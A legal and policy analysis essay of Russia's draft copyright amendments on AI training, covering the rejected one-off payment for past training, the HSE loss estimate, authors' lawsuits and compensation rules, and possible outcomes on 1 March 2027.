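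The distinction suggests a narrower payment the Council could have considered. Igor Bederov, founder of the investigation firm Internet-Rozysk, told Inc. Russia that pirated copies should be treated separately from material that developers obtained lawfully or that was open to analysis. A duty to pay only for works in pirate collections with surviving catalogues would have required much less guesswork than a duty covering all training. It would have exempted web scraping, which rights holders would have disliked, but it would have covered the conduct that is hardest to defend. The published versions of Article 2 seem to have required payment either for all training or for none.

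### Financial risk and foreign competition

The lawyers who warned of unpredictable financial risks were right about the proposal as it stood. A developer reading it in August could not have worked out whether it would owe a hundred thousand roubles or a billion. It also could not have reduced the payment, because it had already used the data, whereas companies can limit future payments by training on less data or choosing free works.

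Most of this was a drafting fault. Parliament could have set a maximum rate in the law, exempted small companies and let the others pay over several years. The Council accepted similar uncertainty about future payments, whose rates are also unknown. Dropping the payment still leaves developers at risk, because authors may sue over past training. A one-off payment that settled those claims would have made a developer's position more predictable.

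The competitiveness argument starts from a sound premise. A payment for past training would probably have spared foreign companies that trained their models abroad and fallen most heavily on Russian companies that built large models from scratch. The future payments would probably do the same.

Still, a one-off payment for past use does less harm to competitiveness than a payment for future use, because it does not make the next training run or the next answer to a user more expensive. It could be fatal for a start-up, but it need not be for the largest members of the Alliance. Sber made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, so a bill of a billion roubles would have been less than a thousandth of that year's profit.

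Competitiveness is a stronger argument against the remuneration that the Council approved, which raises the cost of every future model, than against a one-off payment for past training. The Council evidently thought that Russian developers could bear that cost. The argument may have helped persuade members who already disliked the one-off payment, but it doesn't explain why they treated past and future training so differently.

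The payment could also worry investors, because a state that charges companies once for past training could later charge them for something else. A developer might then hesitate to spend heavily on a model there. It would be a mistake to dismiss this concern, but authors could raise a similar one about a state that lets others use their work for free and then declines to charge for that past use.

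### The case for paying

The simplest argument for the payment is that developers used people's work without asking. Nikita Danilov of the National Federation of the Music Industry told Kommersant that training may break the existing rule that commercial use needs the rights holder's consent. The Council's draft would class such training as use. A novelist who deserves money when a developer trains on her work in April 2027 seems to deserve it for the same training in April 2025.

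A developer could answer that if past training infringed copyright, the novelist can sue and needs no special payment, and if it did not, she is owed nothing.

The first half of the dilemma is true in theory but not much help in practice, because the company holds the evidence. A common fund is useful when millions of people have small claims that none of them can prove. The second half assumes that people owe money only for unlawful acts, but the Code already requires payment for lawful private copying, and the draft would require it for lawful training. The remaining objection is that a company that acted lawfully in 2023 could not have known it would have to pay later. That is a fair reason to keep the payment small, and perhaps a reason not to have one.

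Another argument is that developers still benefit from past training. A model trained in 2025 may still be in paid use in 2028. Some of its value remains even after it is retired, because developers often train new models partly on the answers of older ones. Filatov expects AI subscriptions to bring in huge revenues. But language models go out of date quickly, and much of what a company learned from a 2021 model may be worth little by now. This argument therefore supports an annual charge on models still in use more than a single payment for everything ever trained. An annual charge would also raise fewer problems of retroactivity, because it would apply to future use.

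I think the strongest argument for the payment, and the one the published debate most neglects, is its effect on competition between developers. Suppose one company trained on 100,000 Russian novels in 2025 and a competitor wants to do the same in 2027. At a hypothetical rate of 100 roubles per novel, the newcomer pays 10 million roubles, while the older company pays nothing and has already had two years of income from its model. The Alliance worries that Russian firms will be at a disadvantage to foreign ones, but the version of Article 2 that the Council chose also puts new Russian firms at a disadvantage to established ones, several of which belong to the Alliance.

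The advantage could be large in the first few years, but it should shrink because the older company will have to pay when it trains its next model on the same novels.

Dropping the payment also gives companies a reason to bring large training runs forward to February 2027 if they can. Developers have known since August 2026 that training would probably require payment from March 2027. The rejected version would have removed this incentive because it covered all use before the amendments took effect.

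The usual objections to retroactivity are much weaker for those months. A developer that starts a training run in December 2026 knows about the draft, can keep a list of its data and can leave protected works out. The Council could have charged only for training done after it published the draft. Authors whose works developers had used years before would have received nothing, but the payment would have covered those months, and developers would have had notice.

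### The estimate of a trillion roubles

Reports on the payment often mention an estimate by the Higher School of Economics (HSE University) of losses of up to a trillion roubles by 2030. Kommersant mentioned it alongside the question of how much authors would get, so readers could easily mistake it for the total payment.

Leonid Gokhberg and Daniil Kudrin presented the study at a music industry forum in October 2025. According to HSE University's *HSE Researchers Assess Creative Industry Losses from Use of GenAI*, the researchers chose the 12 creative professions they considered most vulnerable. They estimated what share of the content AI would generate in each type of work, and then how far the income of "traditional" creators, who do not use neural networks, would fall. They deliberately left out benefits such as higher productivity.

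The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast AI content spreads. Kudrin expects AI to create about a third of all creative content, including books, music, translations and software, by 2030, according to НСН's *В НИУ ВШЭ подсчитали потери авторов из-за ИИ к 2030 году*. If the share is half that, the losses should be much smaller.

Svetlana Chupsheva, who heads the state-backed Agency for Strategic Initiatives, said at a forum in St Petersburg that a trillion roubles is also the top of the range, according to Афиша Daily's *Доходы авторов и творческих специалистов из-за ИИ могут сократиться на 1 трлн*. She added that the figure does not count new sources of income from AI or the money that people save by using it. She put the yearly revenue of organisations in the creative economy at 13.8 trillion roubles. Spread evenly over the six years from 2025 to 2030, the losses would be about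 170 billion roubles a year, or a little over 1% of that revenue. The comparison is loose because it sets personal income against company revenue, and an individual translator could lose all their income even if the average loss is small.

None of this measures past training. If a developer trained a model only on licensed texts and books whose copyright had expired, and publishers then used it in place of human translators, the translators' losses would count towards the trillion even though the developer had taken nothing from them. A developer that copied a million protected novels in 2022 to train a model nobody used would add nothing to the trillion.

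HSE University estimates that programmers and advertising specialists will lose the most, but the organisations that have campaigned for payment mainly represent publishers, musicians and film-makers.

The estimate is a reasonable argument for helping people whose work AI replaces. But to set a payment for past training, the government would have needed to know what developers would have paid for licences at the time. So few Russian companies have bought or sold such licences that there are hardly any prices to use as a guide.

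## Which rules govern training before and after 1 March 2027

Dropping the one-off payment did not make past training lawful. Kommersant and Sostav both point out that authors can still sue a developer that broke the rules in force when it trained its model. A novelist whose book a company copied in 2025 has the same claim she had before anyone proposed the payment. The claim is difficult to prove, and there seems to be no Russian ruling on one like it.

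### What a rights holder has to prove

She has to show that she owns the exclusive right, that the company used the book in a way the Code reserved to her at the time, and that the book was in the company's data.

A novelist can normally prove ownership with just a printed copy of the book, because Article 1257 of the Civil Code presumes that the person named as author on a copy of a work is its author. A publisher may have more trouble if it has only a licence to print the book and sell it as an e-book, because the company can reply that the publisher never had any rights over training.

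On the second point, she should probably base her claim on the copying rather than on what happens to a model's parameters. Scanning a book or saving the file already counts as reproduction under Article 1270, while Maxim Ali told Kommersant in August that Russian law has not settled whether training itself is a use. She would also need to show that the company made its copies in Russia.

Both sides might use the new legislation as evidence of what the old law meant. The company could argue that Article 1245.1 would be unnecessary if storing a work for training were already a use. The novelist could answer that parliament would not have needed the July exception if training had already been free. Neither argument is very strong, because parliaments often write down what a court would have decided without the new law.

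Most claims would probably fail on the third point, since the company holds the evidence. A Russian court can help the novelist by ordering a party to produce documents that the other side cannot get for itself, and by appointing an expert. Under Article 79 of the Civil Procedure Code, which would govern a suit by an individual author, the court may treat a fact as proved if a party refuses to give the expert the necessary materials. This helps against a developer that has the dataset and won't open it, but much less against one that deleted the dataset before anyone complained.

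Even without the dataset, an expert with access to the model could compare how well it predicts the writer's published text and a close paraphrase. If it predicts the real text much better, that text was probably in its training data. The test works best for passages that appeared in the data many times. For a novel that appeared only once in a large model's training data, the difference may be too small to distinguish from chance. Quotations in reviews could also make the model better at predicting the real text.

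If she proves all three points, the company must show that it had permission or that a free use applied. Acting carefully is generally no defence, because Article 1250 makes businesses liable for infringement regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure.

### Russian rulings on AI

No Russian ruling on AI training seems to have appeared since August, when Ali said there was none. That month The Insider, a Russian-language investigative outlet, reviewed several Russian disputes involving neural networks, all of which concern things people made, or said they had made, with AI.

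The most relevant case is A56-52652/2024, in which the defendant said that a disputed picture came from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court found that the picture reproduced the claimant's photograph with slight processing, and ruled that this infringed copyright. The ruling would help the novelist if a chatbot repeated her text, but not if the company copied her book and the model never repeated it.

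Most of the other cases concern whether the law protects material made with AI. The Insider reported that, in a dispute over pictures of the Mona Lisa and the Statue of Liberty with wine, a Moscow court had refused protection because it did not consider writing prompts creative work. On 24 August the legal news agency RAPSI reported that the Moscow City Court had sided with the designer and ordered an entrepreneur to pay him 50,000 roubles. As in this case, Russian awards can be far below the legal maximum.

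Foreign cases will not settle the question for a Russian judge either. Inc. Russia reports that the US Department of Justice backed OpenAI and Microsoft against news publishers on 1 September, citing fair use. Russian law has no general fair use doctrine and allows only a closed list of free uses.

### Compensation after Law No. 214-FZ

The novelist can ask the court to order the company to stop using her book. She can also ask for either damages, which require her to prove her losses, or compensation, which does not. Most authors in her position would choose compensation.

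Federal Law No. 214-FZ changed the rules on compensation from 4 January 2026. B1's *New Russian Civil Code provisions regarding compensation for infringements of intellectual property* (2025), a consultancy's summary, lists three methods of calculation: a fixed sum, a multiple of the price of the right to use the work, and a multiple of the value of counterfeit copies. For copyright, the main ranges are now:

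| Situation | Fixed sum, roubles | Multiple of the licence price or of the value of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infringement | 10,000 to 10 million | Twice |
| Several works in one counterfeit medium | Up to 20 million | One to two times |
| Infringer also removed technical protection and copyright information | 11,000 to 11 million | 2.2 times |
| Business that did not know, and should not have known, that it was infringing | 10,000 to 500,000 | One to two times |

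Because laws generally do not apply retroactively, the old maximum of 5 million roubles, rather than the new limits, should apply to copying done in 2025.

Counting counterfeit copies makes little sense for AI, because developers normally sell access to a model, not copies of books. The licence price is a more natural measure, but there is hardly any market to set one. The future official rate could also work against the novelist. If the government set it at 100 roubles per novel (an invented figure), the company would argue that this was the normal price and that it owed her twice that, 200 roubles. She would do better to ask for a fixed sum, which is at least 10,000 roubles.

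If a claimant chooses an unsuitable method, the court may now award a fixed sum on its own initiative. The law firm ALRUD explains that courts previously could not change the method.

The rule on several works in one medium could greatly reduce what a developer owes for a dataset. Suppose a publisher finds 10,000 of its books in a collection that a developer copied in 2026. If each book is a separate infringement, the minimum is 100 million roubles. If the whole collection is one counterfeit medium, it counts as one infringement and the maximum is 20 million. The rule fits a disc of songs or a T-shirt with several cartoon characters much better than a dataset spread over hundreds of drives, but a developer would have good reason to rely on it.

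According to B1, when one infringement affects several rights holders, each can sue separately, but anyone who recovers compensation must share it with the others. This makes sense for a song's co-authors, but if it applied to a dataset with a million rights holders, the novelist would have to divide her 10,000 roubles among people she could never find.

A court may also apply a lower range of awards to a business that did not know it was infringing, but it does not have to. A company could argue that in 2026 lawyers still disagreed about whether training was a use. A court might accept this from a company that analysed open web pages. It should be less sympathetic to one that downloaded novels from a pirate library, because the problem there is obvious whether or not training is a use.

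Another change lets rights holders claim compensation for acts that make infringement easier but do not themselves infringe. This might cover someone who publishes a list of links to pirated books for others to train on, even if they copied none of the books.

Courts can also order counterfeit goods destroyed under Article 1252(4), according to Lidings' *Reform of the Compensation System for Intellectual Property Rights Infringement in Russia*. The novelist could reasonably ask the company to delete her book from its dataset. If the model had memorised long passages, she might argue that its parameter file is counterfeit too. A judge seems very unlikely to destroy a model that cost billions of roubles over one novel, but the threat could help her in settlement talks.

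### How long authors have to sue

Article 196 of the Civil Code gives claimants three years to sue. Under Article 200, the period starts when the rights holder learned, or should have learned, that her right had been infringed and by whom. It ends no later than ten years after the infringement.

If the company copied the novel in June 2025 and the author first saw the model reproduce it in June 2027, she would normally have until June 2030 to sue. If she discovered the copying only in 2034, she would have until June 2035. For a model trained in 2020, the absolute deadline is in 2030.

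The company would probably argue that she should have known earlier, for instance because it had published a description of its training data. Such descriptions usually name broad categories like "Russian books", so it seems harsh to expect her to have learned from one that her novel was used. The court considers the time limit only if the company raises it.

Each new infringement has its own time limit. If the chatbot reproduces a chapter for a reader in May 2027, the author can sue over that answer even if her claim over the original copying has expired.

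### A model trained in 2025 and still on sale in 2027

Suppose a Russian company trains a language model in June 2025 on a collection that includes the novel. It keeps the collection, fine-tunes the model in April 2027 and sells access to the model throughout. Suppose also that the draft takes effect on 1 March 2027 in the form the Council approved.

The Civil Code as it stood in June 2025 applies to the training done that month. The draft would require no remuneration for it, and the company cannot rely on the July exception, which does not start until March 2027. The novelist can sue over the copies for up to 5 million roubles, the old maximum.

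Until the end of February 2027, the company can argue that keeping old files on disk is not a new use. That argument becomes much weaker from 1 March, because the draft counts storage as a use.

Press accounts of the draft differ on the cut-off. Inc. Russia writes that the new rules will not affect models trained before the amendments take effect. Kommersant writes that the rules do not cover past periods. Vedomosti's sources said that payment would be due only within legal relations that arise after the amendments take effect. Under Inc. Russia's version, the company might keep everything connected with its 2025 model without paying. Under Kommersant's version, it would owe nothing for February 2027 but could owe something for storing the novel in March.

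The reported text does not resolve this. Article 4(2) of the Civil Code supports the novelist's position, because it applies a new law to rights and duties that arise after the law takes effect, even within an older relationship. A duty to pay for storage in March 2027 seems to fit that description. The company would answer that the Council rejected payment for past use, and that charging for an old dataset brings the same payment back under another name. That argument is fair if the dataset is only archived, but weak if engineers still use it. Parliament could settle the question with one sentence in the transitional rules.

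The fine-tuning in April 2027 is a new act, so the draft applies to whatever the company processes for it. If the company uses only 500 textbooks, it needs a contract, a public statement or the paid route for those 500. If it also reuses the novel from the old collection, it needs a legal ground for the novel as well. It should make no difference that the model first appeared in 2025. The company probably would not owe anything in April for works it processed in 2025 and did not process again.

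**Selling access.** If the chatbot answers from its parameters alone, the company probably owes nothing under the draft for each answer, because it isn't storing or processing the books themselves. Memorised passages are a difficult exception. If the chatbot also searches a library of documents, the company would need a legal ground for using those works from 1 March, however old the model is. Private customers may have more freedom. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, the amendment to Article 1273 would extend free copying for personal purposes to work with AI programs and models. That suggests a reader could load a novel into a chatbot for her own use, though the reported wording could also be interpreted more narrowly.

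To pay for storing the novel under the paid route, the company may have to report to the collective management organisation that it has a copy, and that report would be strong evidence that it copied the book in 2025. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to delete the collection before 1 March and collect whatever it needs again afterwards, which would avoid any charge for storage and destroy much of the evidence for older claims. The government could encourage honest reports by barring rights holders from using them in suits over earlier training, but authors would have good reason to object.

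### Where the draft stands in December 2026

The draft had apparently not reached the State Duma by 5 December 2026. On 20 November, Interfax described the bill as still in preparation, and Inc. Russia described it the same way six days later.

The Codification Council cannot introduce a bill, because the Constitution gives that right to the president, the government, members of parliament and a few other bodies. Krasheninnikov could introduce the draft as a deputy. It would then need three readings in the Duma, approval by the upper house, the president's signature and publication.

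Article 3(2.1) of the Civil Code bars a law that amends the Code from also amending other legislation. The Council's package changes both the Code and the AI law, so it should go to parliament as two bills, and parliament might pass one before the other. If only the Civil Code bill were in force on 1 March, the July exception would still let developers train sovereign and national models for free, while the Code required payment. The Code would probably prevail, since Article 3 also requires civil-law rules in other statutes to conform to it, but developers would surely litigate.

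There is enough time to pass both. The AI law took about a month from its arrival in the Duma to publication, but it had the government's support, and some deputies want a slower process this time. According to Inc. Russia, people in the Duma called for wide discussion with developers and rights holders before any decision. URBC reported on 18 November that the Duma was preparing a round table on the rights of artists whose works are used to train neural networks. Dmitry Shatunov, a member of the Duma's committee on digital development and AI, said the law could require royalties for these artists.

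The government has to write the decree on remuneration and the requirements for posting bans, and someone has to accredit the organisation that will run the system. Officials can draft the decree while parliament debates the amendments, but the government can hardly adopt it before the amendments give it that power.

### Three possibilities for 1 March 2027

| What is ready | Developer of a sovereign model | Another developer | Author |
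|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments and payment decree | May train under a contract, a public statement or the paid route | The same | May license, forbid training or collect remuneration |
| Amendments only | May safely use contracts and public statements; the paid route is doubtful | The same | May license, but may be unable to post a ban or collect |
| Neither | May train for free under the July exception | Needs consent under the present Code, or risks a suit | May sue over training outside the exception, but has little control over training within it |

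If everything is ready, a model's sovereign status would no longer matter for copyright, though it would still bring state support. The main difficulty is that the register of bans would be empty on the first day unless the organisation's website opened before 1 March. A developer could then start training on every novel in Russia because no bans would have been registered. Parliament could avoid this by bringing the rules on accreditation and bans into force a month or two earlier.

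The second case may be the most confusing for developers. The free exception would be gone, and the law would let them train without consent in return for a payment that nobody could calculate. They could take this to mean that they may train now and pay once the government sets a rate, or that the paid route does not exist until there is somebody to pay. A careful developer would use only contracts and works with public permission, or at least keep a full list of what it used and set some money aside.

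The levy on recording equipment is a discouraging precedent for authors. Part Four of the Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2008, but the government did not adopt the decree on the levy until October 2010. Russians could copy music at home in the meantime, and rights holders waited almost three years for a working system. A similar delay would be worse for the novelist, because without an accredited organisation she would have nowhere to post a notice forbidding training. She could write to each company, but such letters would have no effect under the reported draft. Parliament should probably let authors post bans elsewhere until the official site exists.

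On 5 December, V102, a Volgograd news site, still gave 1 March 2027 as the start date for the AI law's training rules. If neither text is ready by then, the July exception takes effect without them, and developers of sovereign and national models could train for free.

Developers might have to start training without knowing whether their models qualify, because the review could easily take months. On 27 November Kommersant reported on draft by-laws that the digital development ministry plans to introduce on 1 March. Under these, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would examine each model, the ministry would check the application and send it to the security agencies, and a government commission would decide.

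Other developers would remain under the current rules. A bank that trains a narrow image classifier, for example, would need the photographers' consent to copy their photos, or have to persuade a court that one of the existing free uses applies. If it lost, the new compensation limits would apply.

The novelist could still sue a publisher in the bank's position. But to win against a sovereign-model developer, she would have to challenge the exception itself, probably by arguing, as the Council did, that only the Civil Code may limit her exclusive right.

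Delay would therefore benefit the developers of sovereign models. Suppose parliament passes the amendments in June 2027 and they take effect on 1 September. If the transitional rules still exclude payment for earlier training, the developers would never have to pay for six months of training under the July exception. They would have a reason to train as much as possible in that time, and the Alliance would have little reason to hurry the Duma.
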